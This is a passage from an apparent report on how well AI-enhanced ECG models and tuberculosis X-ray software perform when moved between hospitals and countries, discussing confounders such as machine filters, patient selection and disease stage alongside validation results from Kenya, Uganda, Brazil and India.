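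The height of the ECG waves varies more. Zheng and colleagues cite a comparison of people in Scotland, Taiwan, Nigeria and India in which young Black men had the highest QRS voltages. Chinese and Nigerian men also had a higher ST segment (the stretch just after the QRS spike) than White men. A raised ST segment is a classic sign of a heart attack, but the reviewers report that a harmless form is common in African Americans and that doctors often mistake it for a heart attack.

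*Electrocardiographic left ventricular hypertrophy with strain pattern* lists high ECG voltages in 48.8% of patients with high blood pressure in Benin City, Nigeria, and in 17% of those in a Dutch study. But a clinic in Glasgow reported 34.5%, twice the other European figure, so the choice of patients and criteria must explain a good part of the spread.

Ethnicity is also a crude way to describe these differences. *The Impact of Ethnicity on Athlete ECG Interpretation* found 32 papers on Black athletes, of which 26 reported ECG differences from White athletes and six did not. According to *Beyond Racial Categorization in Sports Cardiology*, one team found more signs of thickened heart muscle in Black than in White American football players, but no such difference among soccer players. Sartor, Raimo and colleagues argue in *Race and Ethnicity in ECG-Based Arrhythmia Detection* that race stands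 in for genetic, bodily, environmental and social factors, and that researchers should measure those instead.

Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight* nevertheless describes a model that could tell from the ECG alone whether a healthy person identified as Black or White, with more than 86% accuracy. The patterns it relied on looked similar in the two groups at birth and diverged with age. It also made more mistakes among people on low incomes, and tended to classify White people in that group as Black. The researchers take these findings as a sign that living conditions matter more than genes. That seems plausible, but the ECGs came from several sites over fifty years. If Black and White patients tended to use different sites, the model may have relied partly on differences between the ECG machines.

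The evidence on whether any of this makes a diagnostic model less accurate is fairly reassuring for LVSD. Zheng and colleagues cite a Mayo Clinic study of 97,829 patients in which racial differences in the ECG did not affect the detection of a low ejection fraction. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* reports that a model for leaking valves, trained only on East Asian patients, remained highly accurate in an American population and did equally well across its ethnic groups. The amyloidosis model is an exception, with an AUROC of 0.66 in Hispanic patients and above 0.81 in everyone else, but 91% of the study's patients were White, so the Hispanic figure probably rests on few people. Patients of different ancestry in one American hospital system also share its machines and much the same standard of care, so the Mayo result, though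 a good test of ancestry, is a poor guide to accuracy in a country where machines and care also differ.

### Machines, filters and mains frequency

An ECG machine picks up a faint hum from the electricity supply, at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in the United States and Brazil and 50 Hz in Europe and most of Africa and Asia. Filters remove much of the hum, along with the slow drift caused by breathing, but they can also reduce or reshape the heart's signal. In a 50 Hz country, a machine imported from the US with its filter still set to 60 Hz would leave the hum in the recording.

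Reyna and colleagues had 378,624 ECGs from six sources when preparing a public competition to detect Chagas disease. One source consisted entirely of Chagas patients, and another, the German PTB-XL, was assumed to have none, so a program could appear to detect the disease by recognising only the source. To test how easy it was to recognise the source, they took 200 ECGs from each one, removed differences in overall signal size, and gave a simple program only the strength of the signal at each frequency. The program could usually identify the source, and the most useful frequencies were near 60 Hz and 120 Hz, where mains hum appears.

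In the hidden test recordings, the organisers randomly varied the filters, noise level, storage format and number of measurements per second, and they made Chagas disease about equally common in each source. Very few competing teams had addressed such differences in their own training. The frequency experiment measured how easily a program can tell the sources apart, not how many diagnoses go wrong as a result.

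Electrode placement has a similar effect. If a nurse attaches the chest electrodes too high, the waves in those leads change size and sometimes shape. Software can rescale each lead to a standard size, as Reyna and colleagues did, but this doesn't correct the shape, and it removes voltage information that helps reveal thickened heart muscle. Training nurses to place the electrodes correctly is a better solution and requires no change to the model.

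### Late and untreated disease

Advanced disease is usually easier to see on an ECG than early disease, so a model can be less accurate where fewer patients have advanced disease. Jidling and colleagues' model for detecting Chagas disease had an AUROC of 0.68 in a study that began with blood donors, where 43% of infected people had heart damage. Its AUROC was 0.59 in ELSA-Brasil, a study of civil servants, where 16% did. When only people with heart damage counted as positive, the figures rose to 0.82 and 0.77, although the second is based on just 46 people with heart damage.

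The competition produced a similar result with dozens of models. It scored each model by the share of infected people who appeared among the 5% of patients the model ranked as most likely to have Chagas disease, a limit chosen to match Brazil's capacity for blood tests. Random selection would find 5% of infected people. The median model found 27.9% in the first set of hidden recordings, which came from the blood donor study, and 10.0% among the mostly symptom-free civil servants in ELSA-Brasil, a fall of 64%. Labelling may explain part of this fall, because ELSA-Brasil accepted a single positive blood test as evidence of infection, and where an infection is rare, some single positives are false.

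Late presentation can raise a model's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Fetal and Pediatric Echocardiography* notes that rheumatic heart disease is often detected late, with severe valve damage and heart failure, and a model may do well with such patients. High accuracy on a hospital ward is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy in a screening programme, which aims to find people early, while treatment can still prevent the damage.

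Treatment also changes the ECG. In Reyna and colleagues' analysis, the pattern made by a pacemaker was one of the strongest clues to Chagas disease. Where patients with the same heart damage never receive a pacemaker, that clue is missing, and a model that relies on it will underestimate their risk.

### Who gets an ECG and who gets a scan

Training sets for LVSD, like the Columbia one, include only patients who reached a clinic and whose doctor ordered an echocardiogram. Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) reports that in southern Africa, distance, incomplete records and disconnected computer systems keep many rural patients out of the data. Requiring an echocardiogram can exclude far more people. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) required patients with matching ECGs and echocardiograms,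 and selected 16,621 (3.5%) of the 479,089 people in a Tianjin hospital's records.

The harm depends on how doctors choose whom to scan. Suppose 10,000 adults have had an ECG. Of the 1,000 whose ECG shows a certain sign, 200 have left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD). Of the 9,000 without the sign, 180 have LVSD. Doctors scan half of the people with the sign, whether or not they feel ill. They scan people without the sign only if they are breathless, and in this group half of those with LVSD and 5% of those without it are breathless.

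| | LVSD among all 10,000 | LVSD among those scanned | Scanned figure, corrected for disease frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the ECG sign | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 4.2% |
| Without the ECG sign | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 90 of 531 (17%) | 3.4% |

In the whole population, people with the sign have a tenfold higher risk of LVSD, but a model trained on the scanned patients would learn that the sign hardly matters. The usual correction for disease frequency accounts for LVSD affecting 18% of scanned people but only 3.8% of the whole population, so it makes the average predicted risk about right. However, the corrected model still puts the risk for people with the sign at 4.2%, when their true risk is 20%. Using it to choose people for scans would miss many of those who need one most.

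The top row of the table stays at 20% in the scanned group because, among people with the sign, the decision to scan did not depend on the disease. Castro and colleagues show that, in general, P(*y*|*x*) stays the same if the decision depends only on the recording. If it depends only on the disease, only the disease's frequency changes, and a formula can correct for that. If it depends on both, as it did here, recovering P(*y*|*x*) requires knowing how the decision was made, which hospital records rarely show.

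Tests of finished models have the same problem. *N-terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide (NT-proBNP) Versus Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography*, a review of 11 studies of heart failure diagnosis, rated three at high risk of bias. All three had evaluated AI-ECG only in people who had an echocardiogram, which may have made the models look better than they were. ELSA-Brasil, by contrast, took blood from participants whether or not they had symptoms, and the Chagas models did worst in that group.

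### What national income does and does not explain

A country's income tends to go along with things that affect clinical data, such as the mix of diseases, the age of the machines, how soon people see a doctor and who gets a scan, though income itself does not change a patient's ECG. Ancestry also differs between countries, but it has no fixed connection with income. High-income health systems include those of Japan and Taiwan as well as those of Western Europe and North America.

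These factors can change separately. The Chagas models lost most of their advantage over random selection even within Brazil, because the patients had fewer symptoms. The valve model remained accurate when it was moved from East Asia to America, although both ancestry and health system changed. When a study compares one rich country with one poor country, all these factors can differ at once, so the study cannot show which one reduced accuracy.

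Studies that could separate the causes are still scarce. In *Mapping Algorithmic Bias in AI-Powered Electrocardiogram Interpretation Across the AI Life Cycle*, Lawal, Paton and colleagues (2026) reviewed bias in AI-ECG and found no earlier work that had brought the evidence together. Their search produced 398 unique records, of which 38 qualified.

A hospital should therefore treat its country's income group as a reason to check each of these factors, not as a prediction of how well the model will perform. A private heart hospital in Kampala, with new machines and mostly older patients whose main problem is blocked arteries, may have more in common with a hospital in Boston than with a district clinic an hour's drive away.

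## What happened when ECG models were tested in poorer countries

A hospital in Kampala or Chennai would learn most from studies that run a finished model on similar patients and check its results against echocardiograms. Few teams have done this in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). Most of these teams tested for left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD), and the best result comes from Kenya, a lower-middle-income country.

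### Weak pumping in clinic patients

The Kenyan study tested AiTiALVSD, a model from the Seoul company Medical AI. In 2024 the researchers recorded ECGs from 5,992 adults seeking routine care at eight health facilities. Their average age was 55, and two-thirds were women. Within a week, 1,444 of them also had an echocardiogram, on which an ejection fraction below 40% counted as LVSD. The researchers kept the model's existing cut-off score of 0.097, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2025). The first results were presented at the society's congress.

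The full paper appeared in *JAMA Cardiology* in May 2026. Echocardiograms showed LVSD in 204 of the 1,444 people. The model flagged about 195 of the 204, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Its specificity was 79.4%, or about 256 false alarms among the 1,240 people without LVSD. The negative predictive value was 99.1% and the AUROC was 0.96. The model performed about equally well in people with known cardiovascular disease, those at high risk and those at low risk.

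UT Southwestern's *AI-powered electrocardiogram detects early signs of heart failure* (2026), an announcement from the Texas medical centre that led the study, says the model identified LVSD in 14.1% of those who had an echocardiogram. But 14.1% is the share in whom the echocardiogram found LVSD (204 of 1,444). The model flagged about 451 of them, or 31%, and more than half of those flagged did not have LVSD. The European Society of Cardiology used the 14.1% correctly, but it also announced that the model had found LVSD in nearly one in five participants. That figure, 18.3%, is the share of all 5,992 participants who scored above the cut-off, and a high score is only a reason to scan someone.

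The model flagged 18.3% of all participants, which is fewer than its specificity of 79.4% would predict. At that specificity, it would flag 20.6% of people without LVSD, and so at least that share of any group. It must therefore have had a lower rate of false alarms among the people who had no scan. Those people were at lower risk, since 65% of all participants were at high cardiovascular risk, compared with 77% of those who had a scan. A clinic that ran the model on every adult patient could therefore expect fewer false alarms than the published specificity implies. It would also find fewer cases per 100 patients, and nobody knows how many people with LVSD the model missed among the 4,548 without a scan.

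AstraZeneca paid for the study. The company Medical AI supplied the algorithm, and another company, Tricog Health, recorded the ECGs and echocardiograms. UT Southwestern disclosed that Ambarish Pandey, who led the work, has consulted for or received honoraria from all three companies, and that his colleague Neil Keshvani has received honoraria from Tricog. Apart from the conflict of interest, having one company record every ECG probably made the recordings more uniform than they would be if eight facilities each used their own machines and staff.

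*External validation of an electrocardiography artificial intelligence-generated algorithm* (Mondo, Attia and colleagues, 2020) tested the Mayo Clinic's model in Uganda, a low-income country. The study included 634 consecutive adults without pacemakers at a general heart clinic who had a digital ECG and an echocardiogram within two days of each other. Only 26 had an ejection fraction of 35% or less. At its original cut-off, the model found 19 of the 26 (73.1%) and cleared 91.1% of the other patients. About a quarter of the people it flagged had an ejection fraction that low. The AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.93 at the Mayo Clinic. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 54% to 86%. The results come from a conference abstract, which gives little detail.

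The Russian study of the same model also included 26 people with LVSD, but the model detected only seven of them at its original cut-off. Russia is much richer than Uganda, so national income is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of participants is a better explanation. The Ugandans were patients at a heart clinic, and 12% of them had heart failure, while the Russians came from the general population, where the disease tends to be less advanced and so harder to see on an ECG.

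*Left ventricular systolic dysfunction predicted by artificial intelligence using the electrocardiogram* (Brito, Attia and colleagues, 2021) tested the Mayo model on 1,304 people with Chagas disease, confirmed by blood tests, from 21 towns in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. An echocardiogram, usually done on the same day as the ECG, found an ejection fraction below 40% in 93 of them (7.1%). The model's AUROC for detecting these cases was 0.839. At a cut-off of 0.40, its sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 83%, but the researchers chose that cut-off using the same patients, so both figures are probably a little too high.

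These patients were a hard test for a model from Minnesota. To join the study they had needed an abnormal ECG some years earlier, and 59.5% had a major abnormality in the recordings the model read. Almost a third had right bundle branch block, a delay in one branch of the heart's wiring that is typical of Chagas disease. Most people with this block did not have LVSD, and the model may confuse the two. Brito and colleagues also tested a version that combined the AI score with the patient's sex and a blood test for NT-proBNP, a substance that a strained heart releases. Of the people this version wrongly flagged, 41.5% had the block, compared with 25.3% of those it correctly flagged. Adding sex and the blood test still raised specificity from 83% to 91% and left sensitivity at 73%. A clinic that can afford the blood test but has a long queue for scans could use this version to remove nearly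 half of the false alarms.

All of these models need digital recordings, which many clinics do not have. In *Smartphone-based AI-enhanced ECG Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction in Chagas Disease*, Gebran, Leyva and colleagues photographed paper ECGs with a phone and used a model to detect LVSD in the photos. They report high sensitivity and a high negative predictive value in Chagas patients, and accuracy that held up when ECG quality varied. Their highlights do not mention specificity. A model can reach high sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone, so a clinic would need to know the false-alarm rate before adopting the method.

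### Weak pumping in people who feel well

A screening programme needs evidence from people who have not gone to a doctor with symptoms. ELSA-Brasil, a study of Brazilian civil servants, comes close to providing it. Its staff gave echocardiograms to a random tenth of participants, with priority for those over 55, rather than selecting people for breathlessness or an abnormal ECG.

Santana, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Uso da Inteligência Artificial Aplicada ao Eletrocardiograma*, used these participants to test a model from Yale University's hospital in Connecticut. The model was trained on ECG images and counts a predicted probability above 10% as positive. Of 2,567 people, 29 (1.1%) had an ejection fraction below 40%. The AUROC was 0.947, almost the same as the 0.949 its developers had reported across six centres, one of which was ELSA-Brasil. At the 10% cut-off, the model detected 20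 of the 29 cases, a sensitivity of 69%, compared with 90% in the original work. Chance could explain some of that gap but probably not all of it, since the plausible range for 20 out of 29 is about 51% to 83%.

Specificity was 97.6%, so the model raised only 62 false alarms. As with the Mayo model in Russia, it still ranked patients well, but the original cut-off missed too many cases.

The model was still much better than the usual alternative, which is to refer everyone with a major abnormality on the ordinary ECG report. Santana and colleagues found that this rule caught five of the 29 people with LVSD and raised 413 false alarms.

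Conditions in ELSA-Brasil were unusually good. Trained staff used one make of ECG machine, and the researchers do not know how well the model would work on less careful recordings. They also lost the ECGs of 829 of the 3,396 people who had both tests, probably when sending them abroad to be run through the model. These people had much the same risk profile as the rest. A public clinic that depends on a remote server could lose recordings in the same way.

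The reference standard was also weaker than it looks. ELSA-Brasil and the Ugandan clinic both calculated ejection fraction with the Teichholz method, which estimates the volume of the heart's main chamber from its width along a single line. This is inaccurate when one part of the wall moves less than the rest, as often happens after a heart attack. Brito and colleagues used Simpson's method, which traces the outline of the whole chamber. With only 26 or 29 cases in a study, two or three wrong echocardiogram results would noticeably change the sensitivity.

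### Old heart attacks and hidden atrial fibrillation

The main Indian evidence concerns a different task and a model that researchers retrained locally. In *AI-Enhanced Handheld ECGs to Screen for Prior Myocardial Infarction in Rural India*, Wang, Schubert and colleagues (2026) wanted to find people who had had a heart attack without knowing it, since cheap drugs can help prevent another. In 2023 they enrolled 5,301 adults aged 40 or over at health camps in primary health centres in five districts of Tamil Nadu. Each person had an ECG, recorded with a $60 handheld single-lead device, and an echocardiogram. A cardiologist checked the echocardiogram for abnormal movement in part of the heart wall, a sign of an old heart attack.

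The team trained a model on Swedish hospital records and then continued its training on data from 40% of the Indian participants. In the other 60%, the model's ECG score combined with age and sex had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for an American risk calculator that many doctors use. The abnormality was present in 1.5% of people overall and in 9.3% of those the model ranked in the top 2.5%.

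The counts behind these percentages are modest. The 60% comes to about 3,200 participants, of whom about 50 had signs of an old heart attack. The top 2.5% were about 80 people, and seven or eight of them had the signs, so a programme that scanned only this group would find roughly 15% of the cases. Wang and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept. Their main results do not separate the effects of the Swedish and Indian training, so the study is weak evidence about how an unchanged foreign model would perform in India.

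Models for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes, allow a cleaner comparison between countries. The rhythm often comes and goes, and between episodes the ECG looks normal to a doctor. Several groups have trained models to identify people who have such episodes, or soon will, from a normal-looking ECG. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms* (Pantelidis, Vythoulkas-Biotis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Korean researchers developed on 121,600 patients and then ran on CODE-15%, the public Brazilian collection. Its AUROC was 0.907 in Korea and 0.884 in Brazil. Adjusting for age and sex raised the Brazilian figure to 0.906, so differences in patients' age and sex seem to explain nearly all of the small drop.

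This is good news for Brazil, but Pantelidis and colleagues suspect that age drives many of these predictions. Atrial fibrillation becomes much more common with age, and age changes the ECG in ways a model can learn. In one study they review, a model had an AUROC of about 0.80 in a group of mixed ages but about 0.62 in older people of similar age. A model may therefore work well in different countries partly because it detects age, and may still be of little help in identifying which 70-year-olds at one clinic are at higher risk.

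### Finding Chagas infection

Detecting Chagas infection from an ECG is much harder than detecting a weak heart in someone already infected, because many infected people have little or no heart damage. The 2025 PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition that Reyna and colleagues organised, is the largest test of this task. It drew 111 teams, and the organisers could train and score models from 65 of them. Of all the teams, 40 met all the conditions for the final ranking.

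The table gives each model's score, which is the share of infected people it placed in its top-ranked 5%. The hidden test recordings came from three Brazilian groups: blood donors, patients from a Chagas research network, and civil servants in the ELSA-Brasil study.

| Team (final rank) | Blood donors | Chagas network | Civil servants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Cardio (1) | 46.8% | 37.6% | 12.5% | 32.3% |
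| DlaskaLabMUI (2) | 35.7% | 37.5% | 11.8% | 28.3% |
| AIChagas (3) | 38.2% | 32.9% | 12.9% | 28.0% |
| Ahus AIM (5) | 38.9% | 32.5% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| CinCo Amigos (7) | 33.9% | 24.7% | 16.4% | 25.0% |
| Median model | 27.5% | 23.6% | 10.0% | – |
| Random choice | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The civil servants matter most because Reyna and colleagues consider them the closest match to a national screening campaign. About 280 of the 13,739 were infected. If Brazil had money to test 5% of them, or 687 people, random selection would find 14 infections, the winning model 35 and the best model for this group 46. The best model would therefore find more than three times as many infections as random selection, but leave 234 infected people undiagnosed. Small differences between teams mean little with so few infections. The team in 30th place scored 13.6% among the civil servants, finding three more infections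 than the winner.

Nearly all of the 359,000 public training recordings were Brazilian, and the rest came from the German PTB-XL dataset, so a lack of Brazilian data can't explain these results. Foreign data did no obvious harm either. *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms* (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026) describes the model from the Norwegian team that placed fifth. The team first trained it to predict blood test results from ECGs recorded at a Boston hospital, then to detect Chagas disease in Brazilian patients. It did almost as well as models from teams ranked above it.

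The scores also allow a rough estimate of how much the ECG machines matter. The organisers describe the research network's patients as similar to the blood donors but recorded on different machines with different routines. Their median score was 15% lower than in the first set of donors' recordings, compared with the 64% fall among the civil servants, who also had fewer symptoms. If the organisers' description is right, the change of patients lowered the scores far more than the change of machines.

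Reyna and colleagues averaged the outputs of the ten best entries. This average scored higher than the winner among the civil servants, at 14.6%, but lower among the blood donors, at 38.9%. They chose the ten entries using results from these same test recordings, which gives the average a small unfair advantage.

### Accuracy also varies between rich hospitals

AUROC fell from 0.93 in Minnesota to 0.87 in Uganda. The move to a poorer country may explain the drop, but judging this requires knowing how much accuracy changes when a model moves between two rich countries.

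Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, used ECGs and echocardiograms from three US university hospitals and Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. They trained the same kind of neural network separately on each hospital's data to detect an ejection fraction below 40%, then tested every model at every hospital. The model from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an AUROC of 0.913 at its own hospital and between 0.905 and 0.915 at the other three, including Tokyo. The Tokyo model had an AUROC of 0.914 at its own hospital but only 0.849 to 0.877 at the US hospitals.

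A fall of about 0.06 can nearly double the number of false alarms. At Massachusetts General Hospital, Yagi and colleagues set both models to catch 80% of the people with LVSD. Of the patients the Boston model flagged, 41% had the condition, compared with 27% of those the Tokyo model flagged. That is about 1.4 false alarms per true case with the Boston model and 2.7 with the Tokyo model.

The researchers could not find the cause. They suspected differences in how manufacturers' ECG machines process the signal, but could not check this because no hospital in the study had machines from several makers. Keio also supplied the fewest ECGs, about 31,000 compared with 75,000 from the Brigham, and a model trained on a smaller set might do well at its own hospital and less well elsewhere. Japan and the United States are both rich, yet the loss was about as large as the Mayo model's in Uganda. Many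 readers would have attributed the loss to income if Keio had been in Nairobi.

Performance losses are not inevitable, either. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a commercial LVSD device on 13,960 patients from four sites across the United States. The AUROC was 0.92, with a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%. LVSD was present in 7.9% of all the patients and in 30.5% of those the device flagged. The team could evaluate 87% of the 16,000 records they extracted. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, single out signal-format compatibility as a caveat to this otherwise strong result. That problem would probably be worse in countries where hospitals use a mix of old and donated machines.

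*Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* describes a test of an existing model on 42,291 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from the Heart Center Leipzig in Germany. The model had an AUROC of 0.88, a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 77%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pools five external validations of LVSD models, including Carter and colleagues', and reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. The Korean model in Kenya had the same specificity as this pooled estimate and a higher sensitivity.

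Results from the rich hospitals also help to explain the Chagas result. The Leipzig model was less accurate in patients with a wide QRS complex, and all four of Yagi and colleagues' models did worse in patients with a pacemaker or certain faults in the heart's electrical conduction. Wide complexes were common among the Chagas patients in Minas Gerais, and at least half of the men had a QRS complex lasting 120 milliseconds or more. Part of the Mayo model's lower accuracy there was therefore predictable from results in German and American patients with similar ECGs.

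### Verdict by task

The table sets the LMIC results beside the American and German ones. Sensitivity and specificity are those at the cut-off each team used.

| Task | Model and test patients | People tested (cases) | AUROC | Sensitivity / specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVSD | South Korean model, Kenyan outpatients | 1,444 (204) | 0.96 | 95.6% / 79.4% | UT Southwestern |
| LVSD | US model, Ugandan heart clinic | 634 (26) | 0.87 | 73.1% / 91.1% | Mondo and colleagues |
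| LVSD | US model, Brazilians with Chagas disease | 1,304 (93) | 0.84 | 73% / 83%, new cut-off | Brito and colleagues |
| LVSD | US model, Brazilian civil servants | 2,567 (29) | 0.95 | 69.0% / 97.6% | Santana and colleagues |
| LVSD | US device, four US sites | 13,960 (about 1,100) | 0.92 | 84.5% / 83.6% | Carter and colleagues |
| LVSD | Existing model, German heart centre | 42,291 ECG–scan pairs | 0.88 | 82% / 77% | *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* |
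| Hidden atrial fibrillation | South Korean model, Brazilian telehealth patients | CODE-15% | 0.88 | – | Pantelidis and colleagues |
| Old heart attack | Swedish model retrained in India, rural Indians | about 3,200 (about 50) | 0.77 | – | Wang and colleagues |
| Chagas infection | Models trained mostly on Brazilian data, Brazilian civil servants | 13,739 (about 280) | – | Best model finds 16.4% of cases by testing 5% of people | Reyna and colleagues |

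For LVSD, the models ranked patients about as well in Kenya, Uganda and Brazil (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96) as in the American, German and Japanese hospitals (0.85 to 0.92). The cut-off was less dependable. It worked well in Kenyan outpatients and tolerably in the Ugandan clinic, but it missed almost a third of the cases among Brazilian civil servants. All four LMIC studies of LVSD in the table had an author from the institution that built the model or support from the company that sells it. Independent teams have not yet shown whether they would get the same results.

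In one test, a model from South Korea could still rank patients in Brazil by their likelihood of hidden atrial fibrillation. For Chagas infection, models rank people without symptoms poorly, even when trained on local data, though still better than chance. The Indian study supports retraining a model to detect old heart attacks, but it doesn't show whether a model would work without retraining.

These tests took place in few countries. Uganda was the only low-income one, with 26 cases. In *Artificial intelligence*, a review of AI for heart disease in Africa, Ashinze, Akande and colleagues (2024) named the Ugandan study as one of few examples on the continent. Their other example was a hospital in Bamako, Mali, whose cardiology department already uses AI, but they found few details about the systems. None of the LVSD tests took place in South or South-East Asia, where well over two billion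 people live.

Coverage of diseases is just as patchy. The published results for EchoNext and the Imperial College model, which check for several conditions at once, come only from North American patients, so nobody knows how well they detect valve damage caused by rheumatic fever. A randomised trial in Nigeria has covered peripartum cardiomyopathy, but none of the studies in the table reports results for pregnant women or new mothers.

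One of these gaps may be easy to fill. Wang and colleagues gave their participants in Tamil Nadu both a 12-lead and a handheld ECG, and they have opened the dataset to non-profit researchers. If it includes the full 12-lead recordings and the ejection fractions, a team could test an unchanged LVSD model on about 5,300 people in rural India without recruiting new patients.

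## What happened to other medical AI outside its home country

Researchers have tested ECG models in only a few poorer countries, so a hospital may also want to know how other medical AI has performed outside its home country. The results vary widely. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis has worked well in several poorer countries, but a model for high-risk pregnancies was less accurate in Nigeria than in Asia.

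### AI against clinicians, at home and elsewhere

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) is the broadest comparison. The team compared the accuracy of AI tools that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using with that of clinicians who judged the same cases. Text-sorting software and manual checks reduced 296,499 papers to 510. The team dropped 339 of these for lacking details about patients or results, leaving 171 studies covering 209,772 patients.

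Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 47 took place in China and 31 in the US. High-income countries accounted for 62.2% of these studies, upper-middle-income countries for 32.9%, and lower-middle-income countries for 4.9%, or about eight studies. None came from a low-income country.

The review also gives a Dagum–Gini coefficient of 0.97 for the spread of studies across countries, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one country has them all. This figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it does not account for population, and the review's maps cover 251 countries and territories, many of them tiny. If the calculation used all 251, the coefficient would have been 0.87 (1 − 33/251) even if the 33 places with any studies had shared them equally.

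The table gives average accuracy. The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI and clinicians were really equally accurate.

| Patients | AI | Clinicians | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | below .001 |
| Same place as the AI's development | 82.9% | 77.3% | below .001 |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |
| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | below .001 |
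| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | .48 |

AI outperformed clinicians in its home country but not elsewhere. Its accuracy was 8.8 percentage points lower outside its home country, while the clinicians' was only one point lower. This is consistent with models performing worse when moved, but there are other possible explanations because the two rows cover different tools, diseases and patients. The review also found that deep learning models outperformed clinicians while simpler methods did not, so a larger share of simpler models among the "elsewhere" studies could explain some of the gap. A cleaner test is to try one unchanged model in a new place, as researchers did with a British COVID-19 model in Vietnamese hospitals.

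The "elsewhere" category is also broad. Chen, Li and Lin include tests in another city as well as tests in another country, so a model built in Beijing and tested in Shanghai could count. The row is therefore weak evidence about how models perform when they are moved from a rich country to a poor one.

The true gap between AI and clinicians could have been anywhere from about eight points in the clinicians' favour to about four in the AI's, so the P value of .45 does not show that they were equally good. The result for lower-middle-income countries is even less certain. If all eight studies contributed to it, the AI could have been anywhere from about 23 points worse than the clinicians to 12 points better, a range that includes both serious harm and a large benefit.

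Chen, Li and Lin call this pattern a "performance parity paradox" and argue that a tool no better than a clinician could still be useful where clinicians are scarce. They also warn that overwork and poor equipment may make clinicians there less accurate, so matching them might not be good enough. In their own data, though, clinicians were right more often in the lower-middle-income studies (82.2%) than in those from richer countries (77.5%). With so few studies, the difference is most likely due to easier cases or more expert clinicians.

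Pooling accuracy across diseases also hides which errors the tools made. A tool that misses cancers and one that sends healthy people for scans can have the same accuracy. Because the search ended in January 2024, the review has almost no evidence on the language models that clinics have begun to use since.

### Tuberculosis software

Tuberculosis, which usually infects the lungs, kills more people than any other disease caused by a single infectious agent. Most of the burden falls on poorer countries, where radiologists are scarce. Several companies sell software that scores chest X-rays for signs of the disease. People whose X-rays score above a cut-off then give a sputum sample for a laboratory test.

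Developers of this software used data from badly affected countries early on. An early version of the Dutch product CAD4TB was trained on X-rays from two sites in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Implementation Research to Inform the Use of Xpert MTB/RIF* (2015). The researchers who used it set their cut-off at 61 out of 100, using earlier X-rays from the same population as their patients. Breuninger, van Ginneken and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Chest Radiographs*, had already tested CAD4TB in the region.

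The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the technology seven years later. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three independent evaluations of three products, from the Netherlands, South Korea and India. The developers had no access to the test X-rays. Evaluators set each product to catch 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. Specificity varied a good deal between places for both the products and the readers, and the two ranges overlapped so much that WHO's experts saw little difference.

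WHO said that software may replace human readers for people aged 15 and over, but made the recommendation conditional and rated the evidence as low certainty. It also said that it is essential to set the cut-off for each setting and population, because the same product at the same cut-off had given substantially different results in different places.

The later paper *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* reviews tests on adults with symptoms in Pakistan, Lesotho and South Africa. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) tested the Indian product qXR on 52,835 people in and around Kampala, most of whom did not report a cough. They recruited people in markets and transport hubs as well as near health facilities.

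| People tested | Software | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,370 adults with symptoms, Karachi | qXR, version 2 | 93% | 75% | *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* |
| The same adults | CAD4TB, version 6 | 93% | 69% | *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* |
| 1,392 adults with symptoms, Lesotho and South Africa | CAD4TB, version 7 | 90% | 68% | *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* |
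| 52,835 people, Uganda | qXR, version 3.2, maker's cut-off of 0.5 | 79% | 95% | Sung and colleagues |
| The same people | qXR, version 3.2, cut-off of 0.1 | 90% | 84% | Sung and colleagues |

CAD4TB did about equally well in a Karachi study where almost no participants had HIV and a southern African study where 48% did. This is encouraging because HIV can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray, although the southern African study used a newer version of the software.

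In Uganda, specificity was higher because most people in a market have healthy lungs and clear X-rays. But at the manufacturer's cut-off, the software missed about a fifth of the cases. As with ECGs, the early disease that screening finds is harder to see. When the cut-off was lowered to 0.1, the software found about half of the missed cases, but three times as many people needed a sputum test.

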